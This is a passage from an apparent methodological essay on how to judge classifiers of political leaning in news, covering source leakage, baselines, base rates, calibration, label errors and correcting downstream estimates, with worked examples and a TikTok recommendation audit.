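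But another result suggests that leakage plays a smaller part. DeBERTa V3 large still had an F1 of 0.912 on the podcast dataset when trained without it, so recognising shows from training could account for only about the last nine points. The descriptions may just be easy to classify, because the shows are known for supporting one side and there is no center class. The possible effect of leakage is larger for POLITICS, whose F1 rose from 0.791 to 0.995 once podcasts were in the training data.

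Neither the type of label nor length alone explains the model's low score on Qbias. Volf and Simko treat the Qbias labels as article-level, which would make the test harder, but the labels are AllSides ratings like those of Baly and colleagues' articles, on which the model scored 89.0 percent. The model also did well on short texts, including tweets and GPT-4's even shorter statements.

A more likely explanation is length and content together. Tweets by politicians and statements written to illustrate an ideology usually express an opinion. A 66-word news text may contain neither an opinion nor enough house style to identify the outlet. The results fit this explanation: when trained on Qbias alone, POLITICS scored 0.511 on Qbias and 0.483 on other datasets, so it had apparently learned little that was specific to Qbias.

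If this is right, house style probably contributes to the 89.0 percent on full articles. The same model's F1 on those articles was only 0.643 when Volf and Simko left that dataset out of training. They acknowledge that they haven't checked whether their final models learned characteristics of particular outlets. Splitting the podcasts by show and the articles by outlet would test this directly.

### Changes over time

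A classifier can also become less accurate on a familiar outlet as politics changes. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on two consecutive years of Salon and Townhall articles and tested it on each of the next five years. The AUC fell from 0.92 on articles from the same period as the training data to 0.89 one year later, and fell further in later years.

Political language seems to change faster than most. *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026) reports that the content of online discussions about politics and conspiracy theories changed most over time, while discussions of food and music hardly changed. A classifier trained before a rent cap became a national issue may have no useful weights for the words people now use to argue about it.

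More historical data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Opinions are Made to be Changed* (2021), stance classifiers did worse as the time between their training and test data grew. Those trained on all earlier years did better at first, but their performance fell more over long gaps. Retraining on recent articles is more dependable. In *Models for Predicting Community-Specific Interest in News Articles* (2018), which covers a related task, only some features stayed useful from year to year, but retrained models performed well again.

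A classifier that does well on later articles may still fail on unseen outlets, because it may rely on house styles that outlets can keep for years. Testing on unseen outlets gives little evidence of how it will handle next year's news if all the articles come from the same period. A developer who expects both new outlets and new events needs test articles from unseen outlets, published later than the training articles.

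### The same articles in several datasets

Transfer tests are also unreliable if the new dataset contains articles from the training data. Volf and Simko looked for duplicates by comparing titles or, where titles were missing, by searching one text for a 50-character passage from the middle of the other. Webis bias flipper 18 and Webis news bias 20 shared 5,132 articles, or 80 percent of the first dataset and 66 percent of the second. About 42 percent of the first and 50 percent of the second also appeared in Baly and colleagues' data.

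These are estimates, because two different articles can match when they quote the same statement by a politician. Still, a classifier trained on Baly and colleagues' articles and tested on Webis news bias 20 is tested partly on its own training material. One public classifier trained on those articles had an F1 of 0.75 on Webis news bias 20 but only 0.46 on Qbias, which shares almost no articles with them. Some of that difference probably comes from the overlap. Volf and Simko excluded both Webis datasets from their tests on data left out of training for this reason.

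Overlap is harder to rule out for large language models, whose training data are often secret. *Directional Hallucinations* acknowledges that the Qbias articles, which date from 2012 to 2022, may have been in the training data of the models it studied.

### If every outlet is already known

If a classifier will only label articles from the outlets it was trained on, recognising the outlet is arguably harmless, and a random split gives a fair estimate of how often it will reproduce the ground-truth labels. The publisher is also evidence about an article's politics. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* followed US journalists who changed newspapers and found that the average slant of their articles moved by 77 percent of the gap between the old newspaper's average and the new one's.

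That figure supports the reply, but less firmly than it seems to. A journalist who changes newspapers also adopts a new house style, and a classifier that responds to house style would detect a shift even if the politics of the articles stayed the same. This is less of a concern here than with outlet ratings, because the classifier's training labels were the parties of the politicians who shared the articles. Those politicians may still favor particular outlets, however.

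The reply is sound when the goal is to recover an outlet's label from text whose source is missing, such as an article copied to another website. When the publisher is known, anyone can look up its rating, as with the channels on which AlDahoul and colleagues tested their YouTube title classifier.

A classifier is worth using on known outlets when their articles differ in leaning, but this is also when source leakage does the most harm. Suppose 70 of a newspaper's 100 political reports lean left, 20 are center and 10 lean right. A classifier that has learned to recognise the newspaper may label all 100 left. Its accuracy is 100 percent if every report is assigned the newspaper's left rating, but 70 percent if each report is rated individually, because the classifier mislabels every center and right-leaning report. If a new editor moved the coverage to the right the following year but kept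 the house style, the labels could remain left.

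## What an accuracy or F1 score means here

Whether an accuracy of 75 percent is good depends on what a method with no knowledge of politics would score on the same items. It also depends on which items were in the test, which mistakes the classifier made, and where the ground-truth labels came from.

### Baselines

The usual baseline gives every item the most common label, so its accuracy is that label's share of the test set. The YouTube title classifier has six classes and an accuracy of 75 percent. Most of the test titles come from Center channels, around 60 percent judging by the scores that AlDahoul and colleagues report. Labelling every title Center would therefore be about 60 percent accurate, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing.

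F1 needs a baseline too. If a class makes up a share b of the items, a program that always predicts it has a precision of b and a recall of 1, which gives:

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

*Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) predicts the leaning of news outlets from their interactions on the web. One of its methods has an F1 of 0.79 for right-leaning outlets, only slightly better than the 0.76 from labeling every outlet right-leaning. That baseline is high because about 61 percent of the outlets lean right. The paper's best method reached 0.85, a clearer improvement.

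Volf and Simko found that one public classifier had slightly higher average scores than the best three-class one, but it only had to choose between left and right, which makes guessing easier. A fairer comparison asks how far each score has moved from chance towards perfection. Their POLITICS model averaged an F1 of 0.74 on left-out datasets with two classes and 0.54 on those with three:

- two classes: (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48
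- three classes: (0.54 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.31

Chance explains only part of the gap. Center texts may be harder to classify, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

The baseline that papers most often leave out is predicting the label from the source alone. In the AllSides collection of Baly and colleagues, giving each article its outlet's usual label would be right about 97 percent of the time, well above BERT's 79.8 percent in the random split. For the YouTube titles, giving each title its channel's label would be right 100 percent of the time.

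### The title classifier, class by class

The title classifier's weighted F1 of 0.77 hides large differences between its six classes:

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Left | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Left | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Center | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Anti-woke | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Far Right | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The plain average of the F1 scores is much lower:

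macro-F1 = (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.86 + 0.59 + 0.62 + 0.73) / 6 = 0.62

AlDahoul and colleagues emphasize F1 over accuracy because the classes are so unequal in size. But weighting the average F1 by class size largely defeats that purpose, because Center, the easiest class, then gets about 60 percent of the weight. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and showed that an additional mistake can sometimes raise weighted F1.

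The choice of score can also decide which classifier looks best. Opitz re-examined a contest in classifying the sentiment of tweets. Two teams tied for first place on macro recall, the unweighted average of recall over the classes, but the team in fifth place had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Opitz also read 42 overview papers from similar contests and found that only about one in nine gave a sensible argument for its choice of score.

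The F1 for Far Left is low entirely because its precision is low. Suppose 1 percent of the 2,043,303 test titles come from Far Left channels, which is consistent with the reported scores. The classifier finds 75 percent of these roughly 20,400 titles, or 15,300. With a precision of 0.18, it must have labelled about 85,000 titles Far Left, so about 69,700 of those labels are wrong. Only 3.4 percent of the titles from other channels are mislabelled this way, but there are so many of those titles that the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones by more than four to one.

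AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that Far Left has the lowest F1 because it has the fewest examples. A lack of training examples would normally lower recall too, but Far Left has the third-highest recall of the six classes. Its rarity in the test set is a better explanation. Training may have added to the problem, because giving more weight to errors on rare classes tends to make a classifier predict those classes more often.

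A title flagged Far Left therefore has about an 18 percent chance of coming from a channel labelled Far Left, so a list of far-left videos compiled from the flags would consist mostly of videos from other channels. The flags could still help a researcher narrow down millions of titles before people check them, since they catch three quarters of the titles from Far Left channels.

### Balanced tests and real base rates

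Many test sets contain equal numbers of left, center and right items. Volf and Simko balance theirs deliberately, and half of the test articles in the SemEval contest were hyperpartisan. Real news is seldom so evenly divided. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label 13,777 political articles from fifteen US outlets. The model rated 21.2 percent left, 60.8 percent center and 18.0 percent right. It rated only 0.1 percent very left and 1.4 percent very right. The sample drew on equal numbers of left, center and right outlets and included only articles with political headlines, so an ordinary news feed would probably contain an even smaller share of partisan articles.

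Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of right-leaning articles and wrongly labels 10 percent of all other articles right. If b is the share of articles that lean right, the precision of the label is:

precision = 0.80 × b / (0.80 × b + 0.10 × (1 − b))

The results for 1,000 articles are very different at different base rates:

| Share leaning right | Correctly labelled right | Wrongly labelled right | Precision |
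|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (balanced test) | 267 | 67 | 0.80 |
| 18% (the fifteen outlets) | 144 | 82 | 0.64 |
| 2% (a mostly neutral feed) | 16 | 98 | 0.14 |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer could truthfully report a precision of 0.80 from the balanced test, but six out of seven "right-leaning" labels in the neutral feed would be wrong.

Opitz points out that recall carries over to new material better than precision does, and recommends reporting it for each class. Someone with an estimate of the new base rate can then run the classifier, count how often it gives the label, and estimate precision:

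precision ≈ recall × base rate / share of items given the label

For the fifteen outlets this is 0.80 × 0.18 / 0.226, or 0.64. The method assumes that the classifier recognises the class as well in the new material as in the test, which is doubtful for unfamiliar outlets. It also needs a base rate, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

Accuracy can be almost meaningless when a class is very rare. The browser study also used a clickbait classifier, which agreed with a human annotator on 99 of 100 texts but had a macro-F1 of only 0.50. Clickbait appeared in about 2 percent of the articles and less than 1 percent of the summaries. A macro-F1 that low with only one disagreement means the classifier didn't correctly identify any clickbait in the sample, so a program that never reported clickbait would have done at least as well.

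### Near misses and opposite labels

Most readers would consider confusing left with right a worse mistake than confusing either with center. Mean absolute error accounts for this by numbering the classes, such as 0 for left, 1 for center and 2 for right, and averaging the distance between the classifier's label and the ground truth. A perfect classifier would have an error of zero.

The confusion matrix used earlier to explain the scores had 200 articles and 53 mistakes, of which 50 involved center and three confused left with right:

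mean absolute error = (50 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 200 = 0.28

If all 53 mistakes had confused left with right, accuracy would still be 0.735, but the mean absolute error would be 0.53.

Accuracy and mean absolute error can rank classifiers differently. Mujahid and colleagues asked language models to rate outlets from their names alone. LLaMA3-70B was slightly more accurate than the much smaller Mistral-7B, at 87.4 percent against 86.9, but had a higher mean absolute error, 0.168 against 0.152. These figures imply that LLaMA3-70B placed about 4 percent of outlets on the opposite side and Mistral-7B about 2 percent. Mistral-7B may therefore be the better choice when calling a left-wing site right-wing would be embarrassing.

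It also helps to know which labels a classifier confuses. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) tested a classifier that sorted articles by writing style into left-wing, right-wing and mainstream. It labelled 66 percent of the left-wing articles it got wrong as right-wing, and 60 percent of the right-wing articles it got wrong as mainstream. This may be because strongly partisan articles on both sides share a style, in which case the classifier had learned to detect partisanship better than whether an article leaned left or right.

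Mean absolute error can reward a program for always choosing the middle class. In the test set of Baly and colleagues, always choosing the most common class gives an accuracy of 41.7 percent and a mean absolute error of 0.92, which together imply that about a quarter of the articles are center. A program that labelled every article center would be right only a quarter of the time, but its mean absolute error would be about 0.75 because it would never be off by more than one step. That is a lower error than the 0.90 BERT scored on unseen outlets before the researchers tried to stop it from recognising sources.

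Near misses are more common on longer scales. In the browser study, GPT-5.2 used a five-point scale and matched a human annotator's labels on 80 percent of 100 texts, but its macro-F1 was only 0.47. The researchers also calculated an ordinal F1, which penalises each mistake in proportion to its distance from the human label, and got 0.90. They conclude that most disagreements were between neighbouring points. Having few very left and very right texts probably also lowered the macro-F1, because each class counts for a fifth of the average regardless of how many texts it contains.

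All of these measures need an agreed order of classes. AlDahoul and colleagues report that their title classifier's mistakes mostly fall near the correct class and that it rarely confuses left with right. This is reassuring for Right and Far Right, but harder to interpret for the anti-woke class, which sits between Center and Right although many of the creators in it call themselves liberal.

### Confidence scores

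A classifier's highest probability can be read as the chance that its label is correct only if the classifier is calibrated. This means, for example, that about 72 percent of the items it labels with a probability of 0.72 have that label in the ground truth. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because two classifiers can assign identical labels, and so have the same accuracy, while one gives every label a probability of 0.99 and the other gives 0.80.

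The filter that Volf and Simko used to remove non-political texts seems overconfident, with a confidence above 0.99 in 90 percent of cases. With two classes, confidence in the chosen label can't fall below 0.5, so a calibrated filter with this pattern would have an accuracy of at least:

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.941

The filter's accuracy on the pooled test texts was 0.904. Wrong ground-truth labels in one collection probably account for about two points of the difference. If both figures describe similar texts, the rest of the difference suggests that the filter's confidence scores are somewhat too high.

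A change in base rates also spoils calibration. Take the report on the rent cap, with its probability of 0.72 for left. Suppose the classifier learned from equal numbers of each class and is then applied to articles with the base rates of the fifteen outlets. To adjust for this, multiply each probability by the new share of its class, divide by the old share, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

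- left: 0.72 × 0.212 / 0.333 = 0.46
- center: 0.24 × 0.608 / 0.333 = 0.44
- right: 0.04 × 0.180 / 0.333 = 0.02

After rescaling, left has a probability of 0.50 and center 0.48, so a case that looked fairly clear is now nearly tied. The adjustment assumes that only the mix of classes has changed and that articles within each class are similar to those in training.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier's probabilities match only the ground-truth labels. If articles are labeled by their outlet's rating, 72 percent of the articles given a 0.72 probability of being left-leaning come from left-rated outlets. The share that argue for left-wing positions could be much lower.

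### Errors in the ground truth

Suppose a classifier with two classes labels a share a of articles correctly, and a share e of the ground-truth labels are wrong at random. The classifier's label matches the ground truth if both are right or if both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.10:

measured accuracy = 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

Suppose articles fall into two classes and 10 percent of the test labels are wrong at random. A classifier that is right about 90 percent of the articles would then score 82 percent, and a perfect classifier would score only 90 percent. Random label errors also make classifiers look more alike. A rival that is right about 94 percent of the articles would score 85.2 percent, so a real difference of 4 points would shrink to 3.2. With three classes, the measured accuracy is usually a little lower because a wrong prediction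 and a wrong label may name different classes.

Anyone who knows e can reverse the calculation:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

But the formula works only if the classifier's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. Labels inherited from outlets don't meet this condition, because their errors follow a pattern that a classifier can learn.

Suppose every article is labelled with its outlet's leaning, but 20 percent of articles lean the opposite way. One classifier predicts the leaning of the text itself and is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the outlet. Another classifies articles by their outlet's leaning, regardless of what they argue, and identifies that leaning correctly 95 percent of the time.

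| Classifier | Right about the article | Matches the outlet's label |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the text | 90% | 74% |
| Recognises the outlet | 77% | 95% |

The test scores the worse classifier well above the better one, so a developer who chose by score would discard the better classifier. Adding more test articles would only make the measurement of the wrong quantity more precise.

The figures in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* suggest how large the mismatch can be. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, 35 percent of the articles came from left-leaning outlets, 34 percent from center ones and 31 percent from right-leaning ones. GPT-5.2 labeled 61 percent of the same articles center. GPT-5.2 makes mistakes, and its prompt assigned every article without ideological bias to the center, but a classifier that reproduced its labels exactly would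 score at most 73 percent against the outlet ratings, even if the two sets of labels overlapped as much as possible.

### What human agreement limits

Researchers often compare a classifier with people by using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. That chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. In the confusion matrix of 200 articles, the classifier labelled 20 percent left, 70 percent center and 10 percent right. The ground-truth shares were 25, 60 and 15 percent:

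chance agreement = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.485

kappa = (0.735 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485) = 0.49

If both sides had used the three labels equally often, the same accuracy would give a kappa of 0.60. Kappa values from datasets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare. In the browser study, two annotators checked whether the original articles supported sentences in AI summaries. They agreed on 87 percent of the sentences, but kappa was only 0.67 because most sentences were supported, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance.

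On political leaning, two annotators in the same study agreed on 79 percent of the texts, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them on 80 percent. The sample is too small for such a fine comparison, since with 100 texts the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Even in a larger sample, similar rates would not show that the model had reached the limit of what is possible.

Suppose two annotators choose between two labels, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 81 percent of the articles and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent. A perfect classifier would agree with each of them on 90 percent. A classifier's accuracy can therefore be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, and so can its agreement with one person.

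It does limit how accurate the people themselves can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves an upper bound on annotators' average accuracy, assuming that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. For two annotators who agree on 79 percent of texts, the bound is:

√((1 + 1 + 0.79 + 0.79) / 4) = 0.95

The two values of 1 are each annotator's agreement with themselves. The bound is only an upper limit on accuracy. Two annotators could always agree and still be wrong if they share a mistaken idea of where the center lies.

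Another way to estimate a ceiling is to compare individual people's answers with the group's. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) repeatedly samples single answers from the human ones, measures how well they match the combined answers, and takes the average as the highest score a model could be expected to reach. The paper stresses that this is an estimate and that a model may exceed it.

A score above such a ceiling should prompt a search for errors. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of recognising emotions in text, splits each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier. If a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the statistical uncertainty, the paper's fixed rule is to suspect that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked, or that the classifier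 and the ceiling were tested under different conditions. The rule does not allow the conclusion that the classifier is better than people. The same caution makes sense for political leaning, where a classifier can easily get an implausibly high score by recognising the outlet.

### Agreement and validity

In psychology and the social sciences, a measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Accuracy, F1 and kappa all describe agreement with a set of labels, so they are evidence about political leaning only to the extent that the labels are valid measures of it.

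Comparing a classifier with a separate source of labels is a better test of validity. AlDahoul and colleagues applied their classifier to up to 20,000 titles from each of fifteen news channels and compared each channel's most common label with its AllSides rating. The label matched the rating for all five left-rated channels, all five right-rated channels, and three of the five rated Center. For The Hill, the classifier labelled most titles either left or right, in similar numbers, and the researchers argue that this also fits a Center rating. But accepting either mostly center titles or an even mix of left and right ones as a match for Center would make the test easy to pass.

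The other two results show that the score depends on what the labels are compared with. The classifier labelled most Wall Street Journal titles Center, which counts as a success because AllSides rates the newspaper Center. The browser study classed the newspaper as right-leaning, based on its Media Bias/Fact Check score of 4.2, and by that rating the same labels would have counted as a failure. The classifier also labelled almost all of the BBC's titles Left, although AllSides rates the BBC Center. This could be a mistake by a classifier trained mainly on US politics, or the titles could lean left by American standards. To find out, people would have to rate the titles without knowing their source.

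To be valid, a label must also depend only on political content. Researchers can test this by changing one thing at a time. Replacing "Mr. Ortiz" with "Ortiz" throughout an article shouldn't change its label. Adding "Fox News" to the title of a yule log video shouldn't either, but it did change GPT-4o's answer. Swapping "tenants" and "landlords" in a sentence about who will pay for the rent cap reverses the argument, so it should change the label, or at least the probabilities.

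## From labelled items to claims about outlets, platforms and audiences

People usually label individual items so they can count the labels and estimate how much of a newspaper's coverage leans left, or which way a platform's recommendations lean. The count can be badly wrong even when most of the labels are right, or nearly right even when many of them are wrong.

### Counting labels

Let t be the true share of a class in a collection, and c the share of items to which the classifier gives that label. The correctly labelled items make up t × recall of the collection, and also c × precision, so:

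c = t × recall / precision

For the Far Left class of the YouTube title classifier, recall is 0.75 and precision 0.18. The count is therefore 0.75 / 0.18, or about 4.2 times too high. The scores that AlDahoul and colleagues report give these ratios for the six classes:

| Class | Counted share divided by true share |
|---|---|
| Far Left | 4.17 |
| Left | 1.22 |
| Center | 0.86 |
| Anti-woke | 1.28 |
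| Right | 1.07 |
| Far Right | 1.12 |

Left and Right have almost the same F1 (0.60 and 0.62), but the number of items labelled Left is 22 percent too high, while the number labelled Right is only 7 percent too high. A count is exact whenever precision equals recall, even if both are as low as 0.60, because the number of items wrongly given the label then equals the number missed.

These ratios apply only to material with the same mix of classes as the test set, since precision changes with the base rate. A correction for new material needs error rates that don't depend on the mix. With two classes these are recall and the false-positive rate f, the share of all other items that wrongly receive the label:

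c = t × recall + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives the standard correction:

t = (c − f) / (recall − f)

Suppose a classifier identifies 80 percent of right-leaning articles and wrongly labels 10 percent of other articles as right-leaning. If it labels 240 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles as right-leaning, the right-leaning share after correcting for these errors is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, or 200 articles. The classifier labelled 160 of those 200 correctly and added 80 other articles by mistake.

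The correction fails if the error rates differ between outlets. Suppose a second newspaper also has 200 right-leaning articles in 1,000, but its reporters quote opponents at length before answering them. The classifier correctly labels 160 of the 200 as right-leaning, but it also mislabels 20 percent of the other 800, which adds another 160 and brings the total to 320. With the false-positive rate of 0.10 from the original test, the corrected share is (0.32 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 0.31. The two newspapers have the same share of right-leaning articles, but their raw shares differ by 8 percentage points and their corrected shares by 11.

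A negative result, such as −0.07 for a newspaper with only 50 articles labelled right-leaning, is a clear sign that the error rates don't fit that newspaper, but a wrong result of 0.31 would look plausible. Classifiers that rely partly on recognising the outlet will usually have different error rates for different outlets, so comparing newspapers requires hand-labelled articles from each one.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

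*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which come from ambiguous texts or chance variation in a model's output, from systematic errors, such as consistently misclassifying a certain topic. Random errors average out over many items, but systematic errors do not.

Score each article −1 for left, 0 for center and 1 for right, and average the scores for a newspaper. Suppose chance moves 18 percent of the labels one step too far left and another 18 percent one step too far right. The errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the typical error in the average is 0.6 divided by the square root of the number of articles. Now add a systematic error that moves a further 10 percent of the labels one step to the right:

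| Articles | Typical random error in the average | Systematic error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

With 10,000 articles, a researcher would report a very narrow margin of error around the wrong average. If every newspaper's average were 0.10 too high, comparisons between newspapers would still be sound, but they would be misleading if the shift affected only some newspapers.

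Even purely random mislabelling makes outlets look more alike than they are. The mistakes cancel only if as many left-leaning articles are labelled right as right-leaning articles are labelled left, which usually isn't the case when one class is larger. Suppose a classifier with two labels mislabels a random 10 percent of articles. A newspaper in which 10 percent of articles lean right appears to have 18 percent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90), and one with 60 percent appears to have 58. The true gap of 50 percentage points shrinks to 40, and adding more articles does not restore it.

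### What the fifteen-channel test can prove

The title classifier's most common label matched the AllSides rating for thirteen of fifteen news channels, including all ten partisan ones. The clearest failure was the BBC, which AllSides rates Center. The classifier labelled almost all of its titles Left.

Chance can't explain the BBC result, because random errors would not push nearly all of 19,547 titles in one direction. One possible cause is that the BBC was labelled Left in the training data, which anyone with the channel list could check. The researchers collected 244,774 titles, but errors on titles from the same channel tend to go in the same direction, as they did for the BBC, so the test has fifteen cases, one per channel.

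Although the test covered only fifteen channels, the classifier got all ten partisan ones right, which random guessing between left and right would do about once in a thousand attempts. It can evidently tell well-known left-wing channels from well-known right-wing ones. The result doesn't show whether it could do the same for unfamiliar channels. AlDahoul and colleagues don't report removing the fifteen channels from the training data, which probably included several of them.

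The test provides almost no evidence that the shares are accurate, because a left-rated channel passes whether the classifier labels 95 percent of its titles Left or labels 45 percent Left, 35 percent Center and 20 percent Right. Yet the paper uses the shares to suggest that left-rated channels are less extreme than right-rated ones, because they carry more Center content, and that the Wall Street Journal has moved towards the center in the last five years. The difference between the two sides could instead come from different error rates on left-rated and right-rated channels, and the trend could come from new vocabulary, since the training titles end in 2019. Hand-labelling a few hundred titles per channel, from early and late years, would settle both questions.

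### How labelling errors distort comparisons

Researchers often go on to relate leaning to something else, such as the number of comments an article gets. They usually do this with a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while others stay constant. The simplest regression is a comparison of two averages.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 articles lean right and get 120 comments each on average, while the other 800 get 100. The classifier from the counting example labels 240 articles right. These average 113 comments, because 80 of them don't lean right, and the remaining 760 average 101. The measured difference is therefore 12 comments instead of 20.

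Labelling errors can also create a difference that isn't real. Suppose both groups average exactly 100 comments, but the 80 articles wrongly labelled right-leaning are angry ones that average 150. The articles labelled right-leaning then average 117 comments and the rest 95. The researcher finds a gap of 22 comments where none exists, with a classifier that is 88 percent accurate.

A similar thing happens with real data. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, compared human toxicity ratings of 448,000 news-site comments with labels from Perspective, a widely used classifier that was 92 percent accurate on those comments. Perspective too often labelled comments toxic when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic.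 This relationship disappeared when the regression used the human labels.

Reporting a classifier's accuracy or F1 does not prevent its errors from biasing later estimates. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers, more than half of them from communication journals. While 85 percent of the studies reported measures such as precision and recall, only one corrected its results for misclassification. In one of their simulations, a classifier with 74 percent accuracy made errors related to the outcome, and the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign.

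Large language models have the same problem. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), when a model labels the outcome, a regression is unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. In a study that compares outlets, the errors must average zero within each outlet. Two equally accurate models can violate this condition in different directions, so switching models can change a study's conclusion.

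*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. It used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with those labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest ones about half the time. The error was usually missing a real effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humor to over 65 percent for some setups that classified ideology and framing. It was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where it approached 70 percent.

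The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The figure for ideology also needs some caution because a conclusion counts as "wrong" if it differs from the one based on the ground-truth labels. For Baly and colleagues' articles, those labels are mostly outlet ratings, so a model that judged the text well could still count as wrong.

Deliberate abuse would be easy. By choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts, the researchers could produce a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect and reverse the direction of 68 percent of the true effects. They recommend registering the model and prompt before seeing the results and reporting every combination tried.

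### Correcting with a random sample of hand labels

A small hand-labelled sample can remove the bias even if the classifier's errors are systematic. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. People label a random sample, and the researcher uses it to correct the classifier's labels for the whole collection:

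corrected value = predicted label + (R / π) × (human label − predicted label)

R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the item was chosen for hand-labelling. In the full method, another model makes the prediction from the classifier's label and other information about the item, but the classifier's label can also be used alone as the prediction.

Suppose the collection has 10,000 articles and the classifier labels 2,400 of them right. People label a random 500, so π is 0.05 and 1/π is 20. In this sample the classifier wrongly labelled 40 articles right and missed 15 that lean right. Each of the 40 gets a corrected value of 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19, and each of the 15 gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0), or 20. Every other article keeps the classifier's label of 0 or 1. The corrected total is:

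2,400 − 40 × 20 + 15 × 20 = 1,900

The estimated share is therefore 19 percent instead of 24. Each hand-labelled article represents twenty, so the average over the collection is unbiased even though a value of −19 makes no sense for a single article.

The margin of error in this example is about 2.9 points either way, compared with 3.5 points using the 500 hand labels alone. Achieving the same reduction without the classifier would have required hand-labelling about 230 more articles. A more accurate classifier would save more hand-labelling. Even a very poor classifier, which would save none, would not bias the result.

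Without such a correction, results can be misleading even when the labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90 percent accurate, but the regression's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. They cite similar work by Angelopoulos and colleagues on prediction-powered inference. TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead build a statistical model of how the classifier's mistakes depend on the true label and other variables, which can also correct systematic errors if the model describes them properly.

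Egami and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every article has a known chance of being selected for hand labelling and the sample comes from the collection under study, so hand labels from last year's news can't correct results for this year's. To compare outlets, researchers need enough hand labels from each. The labels must also be judgments of the articles themselves, because a correction based on outlet ratings would only bring the results closer to those ratings.

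In the tests for *Large Language Model Hacking*, corrections of this kind reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 hand labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10 percent, so ignoring a large set of automatic labels can be safer than adding them uncorrected.

### The TikTok audit of 2024

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) investigated which political videos TikTok recommended before the presidential election. They ran automated accounts on real phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, except for some Georgia accounts that skipped this step for comparison. The accounts then spent six days watching up to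 ten seconds of each video TikTok recommended.

Of 567 weekly runs, 323 yielded enough data. The researchers had planned to require 500 recommended videos per account but lowered the minimum to 150 because the accounts watched fewer videos than expected. The final collection had 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos.

Only 40,264 of the videos had English transcripts. The researchers used three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and GPT-4) to classify each transcript by majority vote as political or not, and each political transcript as neutral or as for or against one of the parties. They grouped pro-Republican and anti-Democratic videos as "Republican-aligned", and pro-Democratic and anti-Republican videos as "Democratic-aligned".

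Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more videos aligned with their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more videos from the other side. Both differences appear to be in percentage points, judging by the paper's more detailed figures. Attacks account for most of the difference in opposing videos. Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for anti-Republican videos among Republican accounts. Videos supporting the other party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9 and 2.3 percent.

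Three political science students read 500 transcripts to check the labels. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), reports the results. On party stance, the models' majority vote matched the students' majority on 95.7 percent of transcripts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.936. The F1 was only 0.784, which suggests the models did poorly on at least one of the smaller categories. But mixing up anti-Democratic and pro-Republican videos would not affect the main result, because both count as Republican-aligned.

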